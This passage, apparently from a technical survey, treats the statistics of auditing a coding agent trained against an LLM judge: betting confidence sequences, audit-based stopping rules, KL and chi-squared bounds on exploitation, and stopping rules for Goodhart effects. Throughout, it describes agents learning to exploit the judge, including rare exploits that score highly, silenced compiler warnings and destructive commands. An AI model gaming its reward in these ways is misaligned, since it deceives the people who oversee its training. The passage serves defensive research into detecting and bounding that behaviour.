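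Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter limits from a betting game. Suppose the team wants to show that the overcredit rate is below 5%. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each audit, stakes half of what it has on the episode not being overcredited. The odds are fair for a rate of exactly 5%, so a winning bet pays one nineteenth of the stake. A clean audit multiplies the money by 1.026 and an overcredited episode halves it. At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is

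0.95 × (1 + 0.5/19) + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

so the team can't expect to gain. At any higher rate it can expect to lose.

Someone who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality, 1939). If the chance were higher, a player who quit on reaching 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds. So once the money reaches 20, the team can reject every rate of 5% or more with at most a 5% chance of error, no matter how often it checked along the way. In the run below, the team finds an overcredited episode in audit 40 and none in the others.

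| Audits so far | Overcredited so far | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 80 | 1 | 3.89 |
| 120 | 1 | 11.00 |
| 143 | 1 | 19.99 |
| 144 | 1 | 20.52 |

The team can stop at audit 144. It could have made the same claim after 93 audits if it had committed to that number in advance and found one overcredited episode, so the freedom to stop at any time required 51 more audits here. Staking everything each time would bring the money to 20 after 59 clean audits, the same number that the Clopper–Pearson limit requires, but a single overcredited episode would permanently reduce the money to zero.

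To get a numerical limit instead of a yes or no, the team plays one game for each possible rate, all on the same audits. The upper limit is the rate above which every game has reached 20. The stakes can change from audit to audit, as long as each depends only on earlier results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the stakes to how much the scores have varied, which gives much tighter limits than Hoeffding's when scores vary little.

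The money in the game is an example of an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property no matter when testing stops. Independent e-values can be combined by multiplying them, since their product is also an e-value (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025). If two groups of auditors work on separate samples from one checkpoint and each turns 1 into 5, their combined e-value is 25, which is enough to reject the hypothesis.

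### The policy changes between audits

The betting game assumes that every audit has the same expected result, given the ones before it. This holds while auditors draw episodes from one checkpoint, but training changes the policy between checkpoints. The confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues allow the expected result to change, and they then bound its average over all observations so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call this average the running risk. They considered a fixed model whose inputs drift after release, for which an average over time can be informative.

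During training, the team cares about the newest checkpoint. Suppose the judge gap is 2 points at each of the first ten checkpoints and 12 points from the eleventh on. The team tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, audits every checkpoint equally, and runs enough audits to make sampling error negligible.

| Checkpoint | Its own gap | Running average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 2.9 |
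| 12 | 12 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 12 | 5.3 |

The running average does not exceed 5 until checkpoint 15, so four checkpoints with a gap of 12 points pass, and more audits would not prevent this. In the extreme case, if the first nineteen checkpoints had no gap, the twentieth could have a gap of 100 points and the average would be 5.

Betting with one pot of money for the whole run is worse still. If the first checkpoint gives 116 clean audits in a row, the pot reaches 20, and no later audit can reverse that. But the team has rejected only the hypothesis that the rate was 5% or more at every checkpoint so far.

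*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses a pooled test of this kind to decide when to stop training a model. The test shows that the model met its target at some point in training, but it covers the final model only if performance never fell from one stage to the next. That is a bad assumption for an agent trained against a judge, as performance fell late in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* avoids the assumption by testing each frozen checkpoint separately. The coding team should do the same, starting each checkpoint with a new pot of one unit.

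Change detectors also avoid the slow average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a detector whose expected delay is shorter when the change does more harm. However, these methods only raise alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas guarantee only that their test rarely raises one when the risk is acceptable. To support an upper limit, the test has to start from the hypothesis that the checkpoint is over the limit and pass the checkpoint only when the audits reject that hypothesis.

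### A stopping rule based on audits

A team can build this into the run. Before training it chooses a tolerance c, a total error δ and the shares δₖ. At each checkpoint it then does the following:

1. Freeze the checkpoint and have it attempt a fresh random sample of tasks.
2. Have auditors score the episodes, and compute an upper limit Uₖ that is too low with probability at most δₖ.
3. Continue training only if Uₖ is below c. Otherwise stop.

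With probability at least 1 − δ, every checkpoint that passed was within the limit c when the team audited it. A checkpoint whose true value is above c can pass only if Uₖ is below that true value, which has probability at most δₖ whatever happened earlier in training. The δₖ add up to δ, so the probability that any checkpoint over the limit passes is at most δ. The rule works for the overcredit rate, the judge gap or exploitation. For exploitation, the team also needs a lower bound on the base policy's gap, which it can get from a single audit whose error probability is included in δ.

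If a failed audit ends the run, the team doesn't need to divide δ. A checkpoint over the limit can pass only if the first such checkpoint passes, because training stops if that one fails. The chance that the first one passes is at most δ, even when every audit uses the full 5%. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. It reduces the number of audits needed for twenty checkpoints from 24,000 to about 12,000.

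But few teams would abandon an expensive run after one bad audit. They would fix the judge or the environment and resume, perhaps from an earlier checkpoint. Each resumption gives a bad checkpoint another chance to pass, so a team that allows itself three resumptions should divide δ by four. It then needs about 880 audits per checkpoint, which is still fewer than 1,200. The team has to set the number of resumptions in advance.

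The guarantee also doesn't prevent a good run from being stopped. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, the agent's true overcredit rate stays at 2%, and auditors score 600 episodes at each of twenty checkpoints. If every checkpoint uses the full 5% error probability, a checkpoint passes under the Clopper–Pearson limit with up to 20 overcredited episodes. If the 5% is divided equally among the checkpoints, each uses 0.25% and passes with at most 15. The chance of stopping this good run at some point is about 20% under the undivided rule and 96% under the divided one. In practice, the choice of rule may matter more to a team than the choice of bound.

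The share of passed checkpoints that are bad can be higher than 5%. If all of a company's runs went over the limit before their first audit, up to one in twenty might still pass, and all of those passes would be mistakes.

### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

At the end of the run, the team usually wants to release the checkpoint that looks best. Suppose all twenty checkpoints have a true overcredit rate of 5%, and the team has audited 100 episodes from each. A checkpoint with one overcredited episode in its audit gets an ordinary 95% limit of 4.7%, which is below the true rate. Any particular checkpoint has less than a 4% chance of having at most one overcredited episode in its audit, but there is a 53% chance that at least one of the twenty does, and the team would pick that one.

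Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) discusses one remedy, a simultaneous bound, which is a set of limits that hold for all the candidates at once. The limit on the chosen candidate then holds however the team made its choice. Dividing δ among the checkpoints gives such a bound. With 0.25% for each checkpoint, even one with no overcredit in 100 audits would get a limit of 5.8%, so none of the twenty could pass by luck.

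The undivided stopping rule supports a weaker claim. The team may pick any checkpoint that passed and say its rate is below c, because the guarantee covers all of them together. But it can't quote the tighter limit calculated for that checkpoint, because the individual limits don't hold simultaneously.

If the team only needs a claim about the checkpoint it releases, it can use far fewer audits. It can choose a checkpoint by any method, such as the anchor judge's scores or a hundred rough audits of each candidate, and then audit 600 new episodes from that checkpoint. With the rough audits included, the total is 2,600. The final limit can use the full 5% error allowance because it is tested only once. If the checkpoint fails and the team tests another, it has to account for the repeated tests within that 5%.

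### Anytime-valid tests on judges and training runs

No published work seems to have applied an anytime-valid test to human audits of a policy while it trained against its judge. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 come close, and Li gives the most detailed results. Li's method detects changes in an API-hosted judge that the provider may update without notice. It has the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items and applies a betting test to the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores.

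The main experiment used 200 labelled items, and the judge re-scored one of them for every five items in a stream of 1,200. After item 300, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by at most 0.07. With the permitted error set at 10%, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, after a median of roughly 500 items. It raised false alarms in about 3% of runs with no change. With only 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, the test detected the switch in 7% of runs.

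This would help a team confirm that its frozen judge hasn't changed. It can't detect exploitation, because the labelled items are fixed and nothing the agent learns can affect them. Li regards this as the method's strength, since it distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the product. But in the coding team's loop, the agent learns to fool a judge that stays the same, so the test wouldn't flag anything.

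Other work covers changes to the agent itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) comes closest to a test inside a training loop. It uses an e-process to detect drift in the reward model and spreads one error budget over an unlimited number of edits to the agent. *SGM* (2025) limits the probability that any accepted change fails to improve a specified objective. If that objective were the judge's score, changes that merely exploit the judge could also satisfy the guarantee, so the objective would have to come from human audits.

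More methods exist for auditing a single checkpoint. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate a language model fixed beforehand, while choosing the most informative samples to label. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors decide during the audit which kinds of cases to examine and when to stop. The coding team, for example, could examine more database patches after finding a bad one.

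*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of agent episodes for reward hacking throughout the training of two Xiaomi models. The developers set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero and used the audits to repair weaknesses in the environments. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models, but this figure counts only the hacks that the checks caught, so it is not an upper limit on exploitation.

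## Does agreement measured before an update limit exploitation after it?

A bound from an audited checkpoint can be extended past the next update if that update is very small. If the judge and the auditors agreed before the update, and the agent changed only slightly, they should mostly agree afterward. Once an update is large enough to change the agent's behaviour noticeably, the extended bound is usually too loose to use.

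### How common a rare exploit can become

Suppose the coding agent's base policy uses some exploit in one episode in 100,000. An audit of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no example, so the judge and the auditors could agree on every episode they both score. The further training moves the policy from the base policy, the more common it can make the exploit. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, taken over the new policy's outputs. For example, a policy that dropped outputs making up 63% of the base policy's probability, and kept the rest in the same proportions, would be one nat away from it.

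To get a limit, sort all episodes into those that use the exploit and those that don't. Let p be the exploit's share of episodes under the old policy and q its share under the new one. The KL divergence between the policies then splits into three parts:

KL = kl(q, p) + q · (KL within exploit episodes) + (1 − q) · (KL within the rest)

kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same chain rule in a proof about language-model training. None of the three parts can be negative, so kl(q, p) is at most the KL between the policies.

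If p is one in 100,000 and the KL is one nat, the largest q that satisfies this is about 12%. An exploit that the audit almost certainly missed could then occur in about one episode in eight. A policy reaches this limit by multiplying the probability of every exploit episode by the same factor, about 12,000, and reducing the probabilities of all other episodes by another common factor, which makes the last two parts zero.

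More auditing lowers the limit on exploitation slowly, because the limit depends mainly on the logarithm of the exploit rate before the update. If 1,000 audits of the base policy find no exploits, the true exploit rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, and training that moves the policy one nat of KL divergence from the base could raise it to 27%. After the same training, the limit would be 16% with 30,000 clean audits and still 9.5% with three million clean comparisons. Only the anchor judge could score that many episodes, and it would miss any exploit that fools both judges.

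### Judges that no policy could exploit

A team might instead look for a judge that never gives a higher score to the worse of any two policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. It defines a proxy and the true reward as hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

A proxy passes trivially if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their first theorem shows that no other proxy passes on any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all slight variations on it.

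One of their examples helps show why. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives one point for each room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the two rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders. They can do so if the robot may also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on both rewards on average. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the attic plan higher and the true reward ranks it lower.

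Training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the first theorem applies to it. Keeping the policy close to the base language model can make reversals smaller but can't eliminate them, because the policies within any fixed KL divergence of that model also contain an open set.

Useful unhackable proxies can exist on a finite set of policies. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues originally stated that one exists whenever at least two policies in the set behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the proof requires. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for a set of two policies, such as the base policy and one trained checkpoint. A judge that scores those two differently either ranks them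 correctly or reverses them. The correction is minor, as the paper notes, and doesn't affect the first theorem.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one and training may never encounter either. For a related problem, errors in an agent's model of its environment, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes ignoring a reversal unless the gap exceeds some tolerance ε in both rankings. The same idea works for a judge. If the judge's score rises by more than 3 points while true quality falls by more than 3, exploitation exceeds 6 points, so an upper limit of 6 points on exploitation rules out every reversal of that size.

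A low average error on the base policy doesn't make a judge safe to optimise either. Suppose half of the base policy's patches are sound, one in 100,000 is an exploit, and the rest are wrong. The judge gives sound patches 0.99, wrong patches 0 and exploits 1, so its average error on the base policy is about 0.005. But the policy with the highest judge score uses the exploit every time and never fixes a bug, so its regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with the best available policy, is the maximum possible.

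Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy then multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales the results. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also starts from this standard formula. With β = 0.01, the penalty keeps exploits rare in this example, at one for every 18,000 sound patches. With β = 0.0005, the best policy produces about 9,700 exploits for every sound patch. The two are equally common near β = 0.0009. That threshold depends on the exploit's base rate and on how much higher the judge scores it than honest work, and the team can't learn either number from an audit that didn't include the exploit.

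### What a KL limit buys

To bound exploitation directly, let e = T − H be the judge's error on an episode, and let M be the range of e, its highest possible value minus its lowest. Exploitation is the change in the average of e, which is the sum over episodes of (new probability − old probability) · e. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from e leaves this sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the range makes every error at most M/2 in size. The absolute differences in probability add up to twice the total variation distance (TV), the largest change in the probability of any event. Exploitation is therefore at most M · TV. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then gives the bound that Wahi states:

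|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M · √(KL/2)

At a KL of 2 nats, the square root reaches 1 and the bound equals M. The average of a quantity with range M can never change by more than M, so the bound gives no information from 2 nats on. For the judge gap, where M is 2, the bound becomes uninformative even earlier, because the gap can't exceed 100 points. If the base policy has a gap of 5 points, exploitation can be at most 95 points, and the bound passes 95 points at about 0.45 nats. The related Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces √(KL/2) with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1 but is 0.93 at 2 nats.

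The team can get a tighter limit on the overcredit rate by applying the kl inequality directly, which uses the fact that overcredit was rare before the update. The table starts from an audited limit of 3% on overcredit, which 100 clean audits are enough to establish.

| KL since the audit (nats) | Overcredit limit from Pinsker | Overcredit limit from the kl inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 3.8% |
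| 0.01 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 74% | 48% |
| 2 | 100% | 73% |

The first two rows could be useful between audits. The team could audit a checkpoint, train until the policy has moved by 0.01 nats, and audit again. It would have to measure the KL from the last audited checkpoint, because the KL values of successive updates can't be added. If ten equal updates push in the same direction, the KL from that checkpoint can be about ten times the sum of their individual values. The team could also stop training when the KL reaches a cap, but a cap tight enough to give a useful limit would stop training almost immediately.

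A larger KL divergence from the base policy only raises the upper bound on exploitation. Wahi shows with three possible outputs that a policy farther from the base can exploit less. The base policy produces each output a third of the time, all three are worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives the second one full marks. The gap between proxy and true reward therefore equals the second output's probability, so a policy can move farther from the base and exploit less by producing that output less often.

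| Policy | Probabilities | KL (nats) | Gap | Exploitation | Pinsker limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 33 points | 0 | 0 |
| Nearer | 1/3, 2/5, 4/15 | 0.013 | 40 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Farther | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 15 points | −18 points | 37 points |

The nearer policy exploits the judge nearly as much as the bound permits, because almost all the probability it shifts goes to the overrated output. The farther policy makes that output less likely. A team that sees only the KL values can't tell these cases apart, so it shouldn't use them to rank checkpoints by how much they exploit the judge.

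### Best-of-n sampling

A team can also raise the judge's score without training, by drawing n attempts and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Many papers state that the KL divergence of this procedure from the base policy equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper limit and that the true value can be much lower. In their simplest case, the model has two equally likely outputs, and the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one.

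The limit on KL is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.8 for n = 16, and it passes 2 nats at n = 20. If we consider only KL, Pinsker's bound therefore gives no information once we keep the best of 20 attempts.

Keeping the best of n attempts, however, has a tighter limit than the KL alone implies, because it can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. With n = 100, an exploit that the base policy uses once in 100,000 episodes can appear in at most 0.1% of the chosen ones. The KL limit for n = 100 is 3.6 nats, which by itself would allow the exploit in up to 37% of them. A cap on how much likelier any output can become is far stronger than a cap on the average log-ratio. Some conformal methods combine such a cap with calibration data, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide one.

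### Using the correlation between judge and truth

The Pinsker bound uses only the range of the judge's error, so it is the same for a careful judge and a careless one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that improves with the judge's accuracy on the base policy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Their Theorem 5.1 holds for any policy π that never does anything the base policy π₀ never does:

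(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀) ) ]

- J(π, R) is the policy's average true reward and J(π, R̃) its average proxy reward.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, so the theorem measures both gains in standard deviations.
- μ_π is the policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that it visits over time.
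- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the new policy's visits of μ_π/μ_π₀, minus 1. It averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it grows much faster than KL when the new policy favours something the old one rarely did.

For the coding agent, we can treat a whole episode as a single action. The proxy reward is then T, the true reward is H, and the occupancy measure is the distribution of episodes.

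The proof removes from the judge's standardised score the part that true quality accounts for. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the policy by a chi-squared divergence of χ² can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any gain in the judge's standardised score beyond this bound must come from real improvement.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a judge score that has risen by one standard deviation, the theorem guarantees the following:

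| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.63 |
| 2 | +0.43 |
| 5.3 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 |

The table starts at 1 because the same inequality limits the gain in the judge's score to √χ² standard deviations. At 0.5, the formula gives a guaranteed gain of 0.77, but no policy at that distance can raise the judge's score by a full standard deviation.

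The three invented runs from earlier, each with 10 points of exploitation, show how much the correlation can help. Under their base policy, the judge and the auditors agree on 89% of episodes, for a correlation of 0.78. Suppose training changed only how often each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs, not the mix of episodes within each combination.

| Run | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Exploitation limit from Pinsker | Exploitation limit from Theorem 5.1 |
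| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.12 | 0.25 | 49 points | 13 points |
| B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 32 points | 11 points |
| C | 0.04 | 0.11 | 30 points | 12 points |

The limits on exploitation from Theorem 5.1 are close to the true value of 10 points. In run A, the judge's score rose by 22 points and true quality rose by 12. The theorem guarantees that true quality rose by at least 8.6 points.

This works only because we assumed the mix within each combination stayed the same. In run A, overcredited episodes grew from 8% to 17% of the total. If all of that growth came from one exploit with a base rate of one in 100,000, the judge's and auditors' pass rates would be the same as under that assumption, but chi-squared would be about 810 instead of 0.25. The theorem would then allow true quality to fall to zero. Training against a judge is likely to produce this kind of concentration.

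Two of the inputs, the correlation and chi-squared, are also hard to certify. The correlation comes from a finite audit of the base policy, and the theorem multiplies any error in 1 − r² by chi-squared. Chi-squared is an average of probability ratios, and one episode among thousands can contribute most of the total, so an ordinary sample can badly underestimate it. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. This approximation is adequate for a training penalty but doesn't give an upper limit that holds with a stated probability.

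Best-of-n avoids the second difficulty because its chi-squared is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the judge's scores are normally distributed and their correlation with true quality is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations for n = 4 and 0.66 for n = 16, but it allows a loss of up to 0.61 for n = 100. If true quality and the scores are jointly normal, the actual gain keeps rising, from 0.93 to 1.6 to 2.3, so the guarantee can disappear while selection is still working well.

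Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the theorem sometimes cannot guarantee an improvement at any distance from the reference policy. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the theorem's lower bound on the improvement in true reward is not positive for any policy.

### Why small changes to each action add up

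Developers often track the average KL divergence per token or per action, which can stay small even when an agent's behaviour over a whole episode changes a lot. Suppose the coding agent takes 200 steps per episode, and training raises the chance of a destructive command at each step from 0.1% to 1%. The KL divergence per step is only 0.014 nats, but the share of episodes with at least one destructive command rises from 18% to 87%.

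The bounds on exploitation use the KL between whole episodes, which is the sum over all the actions. The environment's replies add nothing to it because they follow the same rules for both policies. In this example the sum is 2.8 nats, so Pinsker's bound correctly places no limit on exploitation. For a language model, every token is an action, so an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an episode of 10,000 tokens. Keeping the episode's total within 0.01 nats would require an average of at most one millionth of a nat per token.

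Large KL values also rule out a useful chi-squared bound. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²). A KL of ten nats therefore implies a chi-squared of at least e¹⁰ − 1, about 22,000. Even if the judge's score rose by three standard deviations, Theorem 5.1 would guarantee no loss of true quality only if 1 − r² were below 9/22,000, which requires a correlation above about 0.9998. Human auditors don't agree with one another that closely, so a team couldn't establish such a correlation.

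Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the long-episode problem with simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, so their action probabilities stay close, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also report a theorem that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a general lower limit on the change in true reward. A penalty on the occupancy measure doesn't have this weakness because it accounts for the glucose levels the policy leads to.

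The experiments compared the two kinds of penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the policy learned to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. The chatbot experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

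| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
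| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, true reward fell below the base policy's in all five settings. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented this drop, but gave essentially no improvement over the base policy in the glucose and pandemic simulations. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in all five. Whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence, and the best pandemic result came from a KL penalty on the states visited.

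This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't show that the theorem can certify a run. For each penalty, the table reports the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a team without access to true reward couldn't choose it that way. None of the environments had an LLM judge or human auditors. In the chatbot case, each answer is a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language-model agents that use tools over many turns, as the coding agent does.

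### Errors without a limit

The Pinsker bound requires the judge's error to have a limited range. Kwa and colleagues studied what a KL penalty achieves when the error can be arbitrarily large, as it can with reward models that return any number. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can have a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like.

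For example, suppose an error is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so this adds about 1.5 to the average error, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in a million also adds about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward can rise without limit while true utility is no better than the base policy's.

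If errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average error. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually makes true utility arbitrarily high.

The assumption that the judge's errors are independent of quality is doubtful, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad work exactly right but makes large random errors on mediocre work, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all the highest-scoring outputs will then be mediocre ones with lucky errors, because such errors are more common than excellent work. Selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

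Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case real reward models resemble. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and the reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They didn't search the whole space of texts, so extreme rewards could still exist.

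A judge that scores between 0 and 1 can't cause catastrophic Goodhart, since its reward has an upper limit. But if the harm from failures is heavy-tailed, the first theorem applies to that harm, and some policies within any small KL divergence of the base policy cause enormous damage on average. Training doesn't favor these policies unless the damaging patches also score well. Kwa and colleagues make a related point about a stock-trading agent whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to account for huge losses.

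## When should training stop if the judge may be wrong?

A team that can't audit after every update could assume a limit on how wrong its judge is and stop training once that limit no longer rules out a loss of true quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a rule and proves that it works if the assumed limit is correct.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

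Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Because this sum is linear in the frequencies, the average reward under any given reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

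Some parts of a reward function make no difference to training, such as points that every policy earns. Removing these parts gives the projected reward, and θ is the angle between the projected proxy reward and the projected true reward. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving straight along the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

Suppose the coding agent makes two choices in each episode. It runs the project's tests with probability x, and it silences a compiler warning with probability y instead of fixing the cause. Every policy is then a point in a square. The judge likes both habits, but auditors like only the first:

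judge's average score = 30 + 40x + 10y

auditors' average score = 35 + 40x − 10y

If training always takes the steepest route, x rises four times as fast as y until x reaches 100%. After that, training can raise the judge's score only by increasing y, which means silencing more warnings.

| Stage of training | Runs tests (x) | Silences warnings (y) | Judge's score | Auditors' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
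| Start | 50% | 50% | 55 | 50 |
| Boundary | 100% | 62.5% | 76.25 | 68.75 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 80 | 65 |

The angle between the proxy and true rewards is 28°, so moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. The true reward starts to fall only when the boundary forces the path to turn. In larger problems, the path meets one boundary after another. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so a decline in true reward becomes more likely as training continues. A turn is less likely to cause a decline if the angle between the rewards is small.

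### The stopping rule

Theorem 1 concerns a move from policy A to policy B when the team knows only that the angle is at most θ. Some true reward within that angle falls if and only if

(J(B) − J(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

J is the average proxy reward, ‖η_B − η_A‖ is the distance between the two policies' visit frequencies, and ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy reward. The left side is therefore the proxy gain per unit of movement.

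The proof is short. If a move makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its proxy gain per unit of movement is cos φ times the projected length. The true reward's direction can be up to θ further away, or φ + θ from the move in total. A move lowers a reward if the angle between them exceeds 90°. This can happen only if φ is greater than 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. (The paper prints the theorem for angles up to 180°, but the argument works only up to 90°.)

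Under the stopping rule in Corollary 1, training ends before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of movement is below sin θ times the projected length. For θ = 30° (sin θ = 0.5), training continues while each step raises the proxy at least half as fast as the best unrestricted direction would. In the two-choice example, the proxy rises at the full rate of 41.2 points per unit of movement in x and y on the way to the boundary. Along the boundary it rises at 10 points per unit, or 24% of the full rate, so training stops on reaching the boundary, where the auditors' score is highest.

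The corollary assumes that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases during training, which is true of steepest ascent. According to the corollary, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. This seems to need extra conditions, because a rejected step can lower one possible true reward while raising the lowest one. But the guarantee that true reward doesn't fall before the stop needs only Theorem 1, which covers each accepted step.

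The corollary is a better basis for implementing the rule than the printed pseudocode, which appears to have its inequality reversed. The pseudocode continues training while the gain is below the threshold, so in the example above it would stop before the first step, which has the highest gain possible.

The rule can stop training too early because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle. If auditors mildly approved of silencing warnings, scoring it at 5 points instead of −10, training past the boundary would raise their score by another 1.9 points, but the rule would still stop training at the boundary. The rule also limits the loss of true quality but not exploitation. The judge gap grows from 5 points to 7.5 by the time training reaches the boundary.

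### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with at most about a thousand situations each, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew random pairs of reward functions and blended each pair to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then trained policies with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and later fell.

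The rule prevented every such drop, though 320 cases produced no result because of numerical errors. The experimenters knew both reward functions, so they could calculate the angle exactly. Even with the exact angle, stopping early lost a lot of true reward.

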